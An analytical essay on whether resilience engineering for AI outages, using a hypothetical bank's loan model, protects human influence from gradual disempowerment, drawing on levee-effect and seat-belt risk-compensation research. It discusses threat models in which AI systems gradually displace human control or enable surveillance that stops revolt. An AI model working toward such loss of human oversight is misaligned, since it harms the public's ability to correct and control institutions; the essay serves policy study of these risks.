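# Does resilience engineering against AI outages protect human influence from gradual loss?

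## Sudden failures and slow loss of influence

Resilience engineering is the practice of designing systems to keep working, or recover quickly, when something goes wrong. Much of it deals with outages, in which a component suddenly fails and the service that relied on it has to carry on some other way. Gradual disempowerment is a different kind of risk, in which humans lose influence over economies, states and culture step by step as AI replaces human work and judgment, without any sudden takeover. Human influence here means people's practical ability to shape what an institution does through their decisions, labour or refusal.

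Engineers and regulators now work hard to make AI services survive outages. That work may also protect human influence. One reason for doubt is that everybody notices an outage, whereas people can lose influence to AI systems that work well the whole time.

### A bank and its loan model

A hypothetical bank decides on loan applications with an AI model rented from an outside company. The example is plausible. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites a November 2024 survey in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI, and says the technology is now entering credit decisions.

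The bank's simplest protection is a fallback, the path a service takes when its usual component fails. Applications might go to loan officers or to the scoring formula the bank used ten years ago. A person or software has to detect that the model is down and redirect the applications. The fallback also needs enough capacity to handle them; four loan officers, for example, cannot process five thousand applications a day.

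Failover automatically switches applications to a substitute when an AI model stops working properly. Monitoring software sends the model regular test requests, for example every few seconds, and checks for errors and late replies. After several failures in a row, it redirects the applications to the substitute, often a second AI provider, and customers may notice only a short delay. These checks do not detect bad decisions that arrive on time and in the right format.

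Failover also needs a substitute that has not failed too. Provider diversity is meant to supply one by relying on several independent suppliers or models, so that one failure does not stop everything. Like a fallback, it detects nothing. The bank pays for it in advance and hopes that the suppliers are independent, but two vendors can resell the same underlying model or run on the same cloud company's machines, and then they go down together. Shelby adds that when a whole sector builds on a handful of models, it acquires a shared dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or fix with its own controls.

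A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a process when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. If the model normally approves 55 per cent of applications, the bank might stop all automatic approvals once the rate for any hour passes 80 per cent. This can catch a model that is malfunctioning but still running, depending on what the bank measures and how it sets the limit. A fixed limit will eventually catch even a slow climb, but one set relative to last month's average may never do so, because the average climbs too.

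British financial regulators also require banks to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or largest disruption they will accept. Banks must then show that they can stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

Shelby objects that this whole apparatus is designed to detect services that stop. Suppose the bank starts serving a new group of customers who differ from those in the model's training data. The model still scores every application on time and every availability monitor shows normal operation, but its decisions get steadily worse. The service is, in Shelby's phrase, "continuously available and continuously wrong", and it never breaches a tolerance measured in hours of downtime. Shelby proposes monitoring the mix of incoming applications and the calibration of the outputs (whether about 5 per cent of borrowers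 default among those the model gives a 5 per cent chance of defaulting), and setting beforehand how much error counts as failure.

That would make the lending more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the bank still employed anyone who could do it. Suppose instead that for fifteen years the model is always available and is right by every measure the bank uses. The loan officers retire and the bank trains no replacements. Managers who could once argue with a lending policy now only read its results. None of the tools above would have triggered, and neither would Shelby's improved ones. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about this sort of change across whole societies.

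### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states now do a tolerable job of giving people what they want, without claiming that they always do so or that the results are just. It argues that nothing guarantees this, and offers two explanations for it. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, which is easy to overlook because this has been true in every society so far. An economy needs workers, and firms make things that workers want because workers have wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

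States need people too, to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to that need. A government that can live off oil revenue, as in a rentier state, depends less on its citizens and has less need to listen to them. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs and customs have so far spread only through human beings. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it therefore tended to disappear with them.

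AI then reduces the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave few places to move to. Competition can bring this about without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Expecting AI to take over a job also discourages people from preparing for it. If a bank thinks a model will handle all its lending in five years, it has little reason to train underwriters today, and a student has little reason to become one. By the time the model is ready, the bank has too few underwriters to manage without it.

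*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, adds an intermediate stage in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If these teams outcompete people because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well than purely human work did, important work drifts away from those values even though people still nominally do it.

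As the need for people shrinks, deliberate steering weakens as well. A strike puts less pressure on an employer with machines, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think state intervention can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can buy things again, but citizens who used to fund the state now live off it, which gives it economic leverage over them.

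Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even richer than before, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP tends towards zero, but people live on capital or public payments. Human culture may flourish at the margin of a larger culture made by machines. Elections continue, and politicians turn to AI systems to learn what the law is and how to write it. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or they might live under laws that no human can follow. Relative disempowerment is harder to spot because the usual indicators, such as growth and crime rates, could all be improving.

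The most important point for outage planning in the gradual-loss argument is that AI systems could "continue to function as requested locally" while the incentives of civilisation as a whole detach from human welfare. A loan model could still approve people who repay, and a tax system could still collect the tax. Each system would meet its specification, so there would be no faulty component to replace, even as their combined effect moved society away from what people want.

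This argument rests on mechanisms and historical analogy, and nobody has observed an economy that does not need human labour. Rentier states offer some evidence, but they still depend on people for a great deal. The conclusion depends heavily on whether votes and laws could keep institutions serving human purposes once those institutions no longer needed people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, but a reader with more faith in constitutions could accept nearly every earlier step and still expect a better outcome.

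### Slow erosion that ends in a collapse

A related account gives outages a much larger role. Discussions of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects, have mostly focused on a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact over time. They weaken society's capacity to absorb shocks until a triggering event that a healthier society might have survived causes a collapse.

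She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-made disinformation has ruined public debate, household devices are open to attack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, distrust hampers repairs, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

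Resilience tools are clearly relevant to this scenario. A grid operator who can isolate the damage and restart within hours may remove its trigger. The scenario also involves an erosion of the capacity to absorb shocks, which resilience engineers try to build. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on blackouts, so preventing all of them would leave it unchanged.

Even in Kasirzadeh's version, surviving a shock doesn't prove that a system is resilient. She draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, in which the dips are local recoveries and the overall trend is towards fragility. An operator with a record of successful recoveries could still be on that path. She therefore wants a network of overseers in different sectors to share data and look for disruptions that are adding up, though she concedes that nobody yet has good methods for telling when the total has become dangerous.

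### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both accounts leave out the obvious response, that people fight back. Jedlička objects that the feedback in these scenarios "exclusively" reinforces the risk while the public looks on. History suggests that people would resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in 2023. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did.

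Jedlička goes further and suggests that the expectation of a technological singularity could alone be enough to cause a break in social life, possibly before the technology exists. He calls this break a "social singularity" and considers it powerful enough to redirect AI's development. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss of influence.

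Much of this is fair, since neither scenario includes a detailed account of organised opposition and both would be better with one. But "exclusively" is too strong. Kasirzadeh's zigzag includes recoveries, and her argument that society's capacity for self-correction diminishes presupposes that it has some. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt directly. They describe revolution as the last resort people have always had, and argue that it might fail because a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could anticipate unrest and stop it early, without soldiers who might refuse to take part. Jedlička knows the passage and considers it peripheral.

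The historical examples also have a problem, because a strike works only on an employer who needs the strikers. Writers can bargain over AI while studios still want writers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the need for human work to vanish. Breaking machines does not depend on being needed, but Jedlička notes that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect. He also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacked, that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may simply have been lucky, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. Given these concessions, the dispute is mostly about whether people will push back while they still have something to withhold.

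Outages could affect that timing. A breakdown that left customers without loans or payments for a week might start an argument about dependence on AI that ten years of smooth service would not. If so, a tool that hides failures from the public also removes an occasion to object. This is conjecture, and the same breakdown might only lead people to demand a better backup.

### Three possible answers

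Resilience tools may help protect human influence from gradual loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the strongest short case for this. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system but be unable to do without it, because it has no other way to get the work done. Independent fallbacks, staff who have kept their expertise and well-tested changeover procedures all make switching off less disruptive. On this view, delegation, the handing of a task or decision to an automated system, must remain "reversible in practice", meaning that people have the skills, staff and alternatives to withdraw it without intolerable losses. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat dependence or temporary delegation as disempowerment, which requires that people lose their influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining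 it. A society could therefore delegate an enormous amount and be safe so long as it kept a way to take back control, such as a good fallback.

The tools may instead be irrelevant, because they respond when a service goes down, and in gradual disempowerment services stay up. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority while actual power has moved to automated optimisation. In such a society, every availability monitor could report normal service.

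At worst, resilience measures could entrench dependence on AI by making it safer. Fear of an outage is one of the few commercial reasons a bank has for keeping loan officers. With a second AI provider and dependable failover, it can close its underwriting department without worrying about outages. That could start the loop described in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, in which deeper delegation erodes human capacity, and people without that capacity cannot contest what the system does. Sienicki and Sienicki support fallbacks but recognize part of this danger. They write that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt.

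These answers are compatible because resilience tools differ. During an AI outage, a bank can maintain continuity by sending applications to loan officers or to a second AI provider, and either can satisfy a limit on hours of downtime. Loan officers who handle real applications every week preserve a skill that the bank would need if it ever wanted to drop the model. Adding a second provider gives the bank another model but no additional underwriters.

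### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

Which answer fits therefore depends on the particular measure, and four questions help to sort one measure from another.

1. What does the measure protect? The bank's failover protects lending, and through it the bank's income and its customers' access to credit. People's say over who gets a loan is a separate thing, which may or may not benefit.

2. Does it react to slow change? A check for missing replies does not. A circuit breaker may, if somebody chose a quantity that moves with the change in question. Human influence is an awkward case, because although Kulveit and colleagues have proposed ways of measuring it, the bank has no gauge for it to which a circuit breaker could respond.

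3. What happens to dependence afterwards? It is tempting to treat reliance on a system as fixed and ask only how to make it safe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, makes reliance a variable that changes as the interaction goes on. There is some evidence that it does change. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) follows an AI tool for planning radiation treatment that performed well while the staff's own skills faded, and some clinicians began to defer to it against their own experience. That evidence is informal and rests largely on what the staff reported. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents the effect in its title as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, though it is a long way from a person who gives up sooner on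 a task to a public that cannot govern itself.

4. Can people still do without the system, or refuse it? The two can come apart. The bank may have enough loan officers to manage without the model, while an applicant has no right to ask for one of them. Or the applicant may be free to go to another bank, and find the same model there. Refusal matters even when hardly anyone uses it, since an institution has to offer more to people who can walk away.

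## Levees and building on floodplains

In the 1940s, American geographers worried that levees, the earth embankments that keep a river off the low land beside it, could deepen people's dependence on the land they protected. Safeguards against AI outages raise a similar worry, but for levees there are some eighty years of records on what people did once they felt safe.

The Flood Control Act of 1936 began what *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) describes as the largest expansion of flood defences in American history. Within three decades, federal engineers had protected about 5 per cent of the country's land. Gilbert White finished his dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, at the University of Chicago in 1942, during this expansion. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which built the defences, credits him with showing that such structures are sometimes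 less reliable than planned. He also showed that they can increase flood damage, because people unaware of the risk live and invest on the land behind them.

A levee stops the small floods that came every few years. Residents stop thinking about floods, and people build houses and factories on land once left to cattle. This response is a case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safeguard has made doing so less dangerous. When a flood too big for the levee arrives, it reaches far more property than it would have before the levee was built. Geographers now call this the levee effect.

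*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, a study of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, opens with the example of Char Jabbar, a village where many people settled behind new levees built in 1964. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. Nobody knows how many would have died without the levees, but fewer people would have been living in the village.

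In 1958 White and five colleagues published a survey of building on urban floodplains. By then the United States had spent $4 billion since 1936 on reducing flood danger, and *Resources* ran the headline "The rush to build below the flood marks."

### How protection wears away flood memory

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned White's account into a small mathematical model in which the river and the town alter each other. It follows four quantities through time: the height of the levees, the size of the settlement, its distance from the river, and the residents' awareness of flood risk, which works as a kind of memory. Awareness, *M*, changes by a simple rule:

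*dM/dt* = *S* − *μM*

The left side is the rate at which awareness changes. *S* is the shock of a flood, which is zero except at the moment water enters the town. *μ* is the rate of forgetting. Di Baldassarre and colleagues set it at 0.05 a year, so awareness halves in about 15 years if no flood comes. At that rate, a town that floods every ten years still has about 60 per cent of its awareness when the next flood arrives. After a century without floods, less than 1 per cent is left.

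A levee affects *S* in two ways. It keeps most floods out, so shocks come less often. And when water does get in and the town responds by raising the levee, people feel they have dealt with the problem, which halves the shock in the simulations. The forgetting term doesn't depend on the actual danger, so awareness fades at the same rate whether the levee is about to fail or the river has dried up.

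In the model, land near the river is good for trade, so as people forget past floods, the settlement moves towards the water and grows faster. A large settlement moves more slowly than a small one, so growth makes retreat harder. The town raises its levee only after a flood whose damage exceeded the cost of the work, and only if it can still afford it. It builds to slightly above the level of that flood. Levees also confine the river, which raises high water by half the levee's height in these simulations. A 6-metre levee therefore keeps out only floods that would have stood less than 3 metres above the banks without it.

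Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the model for 2,000 years on an imaginary community called WetTown. When levees were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the town but did modest damage. When levees were cheap, rare catastrophic floods replaced the small ones. At a moderate price, WetTown could not afford levees until about year 700. It then built them, lost awareness of the flood risk and moved closer to the river.

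The effect on prosperity depended on the quality of the levees. When levees lost half their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grew most slowly of the three. When they lost only about 5 per cent in that time, the same town grew fastest, even though its few floods were the most destructive. The model therefore does not imply that levees are a mistake, but a community can do very well behind a good one while remaining much more exposed than its neighbours.

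The authors call their model an "educated hypothesis" and do not claim that it predicts what will happen in any particular place. Its boldest assumption is that only floods create awareness. They base this partly on interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas. Of these, 90 per cent named experience of past floods as the main source of their awareness, while 5 per cent mentioned official information. The history of Occhiobello, a town on the Po in Italy, resembles the pattern in the model. Its population grew as its levees rose, then fell sharply after a levee failed in 1951. The town then got higher levees, and its population began growing again.

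Floods can also prompt better responses than building higher levees. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015), in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, note that governments often respond to a flood with early warning systems, awareness programmes and changes to land-use planning. A levee that prevents the flood also removes the prompt for these measures.

### What happened behind American levees

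Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, tested whether levees lead to more building on floodplains. Because a floodplain town might have grown without a levee, they compared the spread of urban land on the protected floodplain with its spread across the surrounding county, before and after the year the levee was built. They did this for thousands of American levee systems, using about 70 years of annual land-use data.

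Growth sped up more on the protected floodplains than in the counties, especially in the central and western states. Individual places varied a lot, and in some counties growth slowed after the levee was built. The comparison accounts for county-wide booms, but it is less effective at ruling out that governments chose to protect floodplains where they already expected growth.

House prices show part of the incentive. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used repeated sales of the same homes to measure how levees built by the Army Corps after 1990 affected nearby prices. Protected homes gained 2.8 per cent in value on average. Nearby unprotected homes lost as much as 1.1 per cent, because a levee pushes some of the water towards them. In total, the protected owners gained $862 million and their unprotected neighbours lost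 $631 million, so the losses offset most of the gain. For 30 per cent of the projects, some of the losses fell in a different county from the levee.

A price rise of this kind gives landowners a reason to want levees and to build behind them. It doesn't show that anyone has forgotten about floods, because buyers who understood the risk perfectly would also pay more for a house less likely to flood. Bradt and Aldy also found suggestive evidence that households use recent experience of flooding to learn how a levee affects their risk, which fits the memory model.

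Ouazad and Kahn's results fit the levee effect less well. They followed neighbourhoods over eight decades and compared those just inside leveed areas with those just outside. Prices rose on the protected side, but population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. These results don't refute the levee effect, because more valuable property behind a levee is enough to raise the loss in a big flood. But they do count against the idea that large numbers of people move in wherever a levee is built.

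The claim that the rare flood costs more is the hardest to check, because such floods seldom happen. To examine it, Nicholas Pinter and colleagues modelled floods of different sizes in the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi, with and without the levees, and included levee failures. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Yet up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk of damage than they would without a levee, because a failure is so destructive. The town of Hannibal, outside the district, can get up to 8 feet of extra water. On these figures, the levees benefit the district as a whole but put many people in and around it at greater risk.

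Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the broader safe development paradox, in which measures meant to reduce a risk, such as levees, insurance or building codes, increase it by making people feel safe. About 70 per cent of the studies reported conclusive evidence of one or the other, and 5.4 per cent found it absent or mitigated. However, 43 per cent of the studies looked only at how many people and buildings were exposed to the hazard. Fusinato and colleagues object that growth behind a levee does not prove either effect, because residents may also have raised their floors and kept sandbags ready.

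### When land-use rules changed the result

The most useful finding for AI from Ding and colleagues is that the levee effect weakened over the decades and reversed from the late 1970s. Levees still kept water out as before, but the same surge of building no longer accompanied them. Ding and colleagues suggest that regulation may be responsible.

Congress set up national flood insurance in 1968. Rumsey (2010), in *Beyond bigger and better*, treats this as the acceptance of White's ideas into federal policy. From 1973, owners of floodplain property with federally backed mortgages had to carry flood insurance. The system relies on official maps of the 100-year floodplain, the land with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Builders in this area face extra requirements, such as raising the structure.

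This explanation has a gap. In *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on the Mississippi floods, the Army Corps official Larry Buss explains that once a levee meets the federal insurance standard, floodplain management stops applying to the land behind it. Developers can then build there as if it were not a floodplain. The federal rules are therefore weakest where White would have wanted them most. Local zoning may explain much of the effect, or later levees may have protected places with less room to grow, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

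Evidence from outside the levees strengthens the case for regulation. *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences* (Agopian, Hino and colleagues, 2024) compared how much Americans built on floodplains between 2001 and 2019 with how much they would have built there by choosing sites at random. Floodplains make up 11 per cent of the developable land in the 18,548 communities studied, but received only 5.4 per cent of the new homes, or 844,000 rather than the 1.7 million expected from random siting. In 74 per cent of communities with any new development, the floodplain's share of that development was smaller than its share of the land.

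Agopian and colleagues leave open whether rules caused this or builders had other reasons to stay away. They also use the floodplain shown on federal maps, which exclude land behind federally accredited levees. The result is good evidence of restraint where the rules apply, but little evidence about building behind accredited levees, which exempt land from those rules.

A study of 500 New Jersey towns by some of the same researchers shows the mechanism more clearly. Grist's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that more than three quarters of the towns had reduced building on floodplains, and more than 120 had ended it. Local boards did this by changing the zoning and turning down permits, without any major reform.

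However, people build right up to the edge of the regulated floodplain. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) found that 24 per cent of all developed land in the counties they studied lies within 250 metres outside the official boundary. When Hurricane Florence struck Beaufort County in North Carolina in 2018, 23 per cent of the flooded buildings were in that strip, where the maps showed minimal risk. Sanchez and colleagues think that maps showing only whether land is inside or outside the floodplain make people feel safe just beyond the boundary.

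That may be so, but their growth figures give it limited support. From 2001 to 2019 developed land grew by 18 per cent in the strip, and by 17 to 20 per cent in every zone further out. People have always liked to live near water, and in mountain country the only flat land may be beside the river. The one clear difference is that developed land grew more slowly inside the line, by 13 per cent, and the rules were meant to slow growth there.

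In a 1977 passage that Ouazad and Kahn quote, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government needs a rule and can't simply warn people and let them bear the losses. Suppose it would be best for nobody to build on a floodplain, but once houses stand there, they are worth protecting. People know the government will protect them, so they build, and the government then builds levees. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that could bind itself in advance built some levees and let them decay. A government that couldn't do so built a much larger system and drew three to four times as many people into the floodplain.

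### Backup systems as levees

The model carries over to the bank from the previous section fairly directly.

| On the floodplain | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Frequent small floods | AI outages lasting minutes or hours |
| The levee | Failover to a second AI provider |
| Building behind the levee | Handing more decisions to AI and closing the underwriting department |
| Flood memory | Experience of lending without the model |
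| Moving away from the river | Going back to human underwriters |
| A flood that tops the levee | Both providers failing at once |

In the model's terms, failover reduces *S* to zero, and the bank's knowledge of manual lending fades at rate *μ*. Nobody has measured *μ* for a loan department, but it could easily be higher than 0.05, since staff change jobs more often than families leave a town.

What the bank builds on the model corresponds to the settlement behind the levee. The more it builds, the longer and more expensive it becomes to go back, just as heavy investment removes alternatives in other fields. WetTown raises its levee only after a flood, and a bank that reviews its backups after outages is also responding to the last interruption, without considering how much now depends on its defences.

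The parallel with levees fails at the final stage. A river eventually tops its levee, causing damage that everyone can see and that people remember for a while. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path includes a triggering event comparable to such a flood, but in the account of Kulveit and colleagues, people can lose their influence without one. A levee that held forever would fully achieve its purpose of keeping houses dry, while a failover system that worked forever could still leave people with no say over who gets a loan.

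Remembering a disaster also may not lead people to reduce their exposure to the next one. In Occhiobello, memory of the 1951 flood led to higher levees and more residents. A bank that remembers a bad outage may likewise buy a third AI provider rather than rely less on AI.

The American reversal matters more than the levee effect itself because levees were followed by a surge of building in one period but not in another, so levees alone can't explain how much people built. If rules on land use made much of the difference, the equivalent for AI is a rule on what an institution may hand over to AI once it has a backup. A supervisor could let the bank install failover but also require its underwriters to decide some share of real applications every week, or reserve certain decisions for them entirely.

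The floodplain record suggests that the most likely mistake with such a rule is to copy the levee exemption. A bank with excellent failover could plausibly argue that it no longer needs the underwriters, and a supervisor who agreed would be lifting the rule just where dependence was about to grow fastest. If the rule covered only decisions legally defined as "important", banks might also delegate many that fall just short of the definition. Kydland and Prescott's problem would return as well, since banks that expect the state to keep their AI services running at any cost have little reason to limit their dependence on them. Pinter argues that a levee makes sense where it protects valuable, concentrated property that is already there, and is a bad idea where it opens empty land to builders. By the same test, backup makes sense for a hospital system that patients already rely on, but not when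 its purpose is to make the next round of layoffs safe.

The job would be harder than it was on the floodplain for two reasons. First, officials can map a floodplain, even if badly, but they have no comparable map of where people could no longer manage without AI. Second, the levees did not weaken the New Jersey boards' power to refuse a permit, however dry the land had been. A bank supervisor can refuse in the same way only while the agency still employs people who understand lending well enough to judge the bank's case, and supervisors are delegating to AI too.

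## Car safety devices and risk compensation

The floodplain records cover whole towns over decades, so it is hard to tell from them how any one person responded to a levee. Individual responses are easier to study in drivers. Since the 1970s, researchers have argued over whether drivers take more risks when their cars become safer, and whether the extra risk cancels the benefit. Most of the evidence suggests that it cancels only part of the benefit, if any. But there are exceptions, and a bank with a dependable backup may resemble them more than it resembles an ordinary driver in a seat belt.

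### Peltzman's claim and Wilde's theory

In the mid-1960s the United States began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment in cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. He treated driving as a trade-off between safety and "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. In his model, drivers go faster when they have seat belts because a given speed is less likely to kill them.

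To test this, Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, and compared that estimate with the actual number of deaths. He found no effect on the overall death rate, according to Vrolix's (2006) research review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. He also found that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents that damaged property had increased.

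Other economists got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits of the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory and thinks the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in each case.

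The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it. If better brakes make a driver feel safer than that target, the driver speeds up until the perceived risk returns to it. According to the theory, safety measures have no lasting benefit unless they change how much risk people want.

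Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year. The episode shows that people drive carefully when they feel in danger. It is weaker evidence for a fixed target, because drivers would have relaxed anyway once they got used to the new side. Vrolix also reports the objection that Wilde never explained how to measure the target. Without a measurement, his defenders can claim that any accident rate a country ends up with was its target.

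### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer on a slippery road. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl used ABS to test Wilde's theory because ABS had done well in trials but few cars had it yet. They studied a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had ABS and others, of the same make, did not. Drivers got cars with or without ABS at random.

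The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. They also caused more situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of the company's records, the two groups had similar accident rates, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

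Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that the brakes changed how people drove. It is less clear how far this applies to other drivers. Taxi drivers who arrive sooner can pick up another fare, so driving faster benefits them more than it does most people.

Disappointing results for ABS elsewhere may have causes other than risk compensation. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and among women driving ABS cars, and suggested that something about the design kept many people from benefiting, even when they understood the system. One American study that Vrolix reviews found that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car ahead but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the car behind had ordinary brakes and could not stop as quickly. The increase in rear impacts cancels most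 of the gain without any driver taking more risks.

### Deaths outside the car

Seat belts allow a test of risk compensation because they protect people in the car but not pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths outside the car should rise.

Early studies often found such a rise. An analysis that Vrolix summarises found that when Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. The analysis did not rule out other causes. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests of car safety policies found some offsetting, but those tests used aggregate data, which can hide other changes on the roads.

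Another problem is reverse causation. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav addressed this by using only the changes in belt use that came from new laws, which American states adopted at different times between 1984 and 1997. They found that belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among people outside them. Without this correction, they reproduced some of the earlier findings of compensation.

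Their results only partly supported the engineers. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's figure of 5,536. Something kept belts from saving as many lives as officials expected, but its effects did not show up among pedestrians.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. Deaths outside cars did not generally rise, though they did in a few versions of the analysis, including some that gave populous states more weight. The longer period matters because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. There was no sign of a delayed rise in deaths outside cars four or more years after the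 laws took effect.

Individual drivers do compensate in experiments. In a Dutch study that Vrolix describes, people who normally drove without a belt went faster on a motorway when the researchers made them wear one. This is compatible with the death figures if the increase in speed is too small to cancel the belt's protection in a crash.

The evidence on helmets is harder to interpret. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants that the headgear only held the device. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests, even though the tests involved no danger a helmet could protect against. But nobody in the experiment was cycling, and a general increase in risk taking is different from offsetting a helmet's protection by riding less carefully.

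### When people compensate

Vrolix summarises four conditions that make compensation likely, which the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund set out in a lecture in 2000. People must notice the safeguard, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to do so. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* illustrates the first condition with the example that better brakes encourage people to drive faster, whereas shatterproof windscreens do not. Drivers notice better brakes in ordinary driving but may never think about the glass.

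Noticing a safety measure won't lead people to compensate for it, however, if danger wasn't what limited their behaviour. Elvik, another researcher Vrolix cites, suggests that people compensate more when they were already adapting to the danger. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when engineers widen it, but widening it should make little difference to drivers who were going slowly to look at the view.

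Israeli police records offer some support for risk compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* compared speeding tickets with the safety systems installed in cars, and used parking tickets to identify people inclined to break rules. Safety systems were associated with more speeding only among those people. Fear of a crash may have restrained only the drivers who already wanted to speed, though the data can't rule out that keen drivers choose better-equipped cars.

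A bank with failover meets most of Hedlund's conditions. Customers may not notice the second AI provider, but the managers who decide how much work to delegate have approved the contract and seen the tests. Saving on wages gives them a motive to delegate more, and they are free to do so unless a supervisor objects. The remaining condition is met only if fear of outages had been limiting how much they delegated.

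### A developer with something to lose
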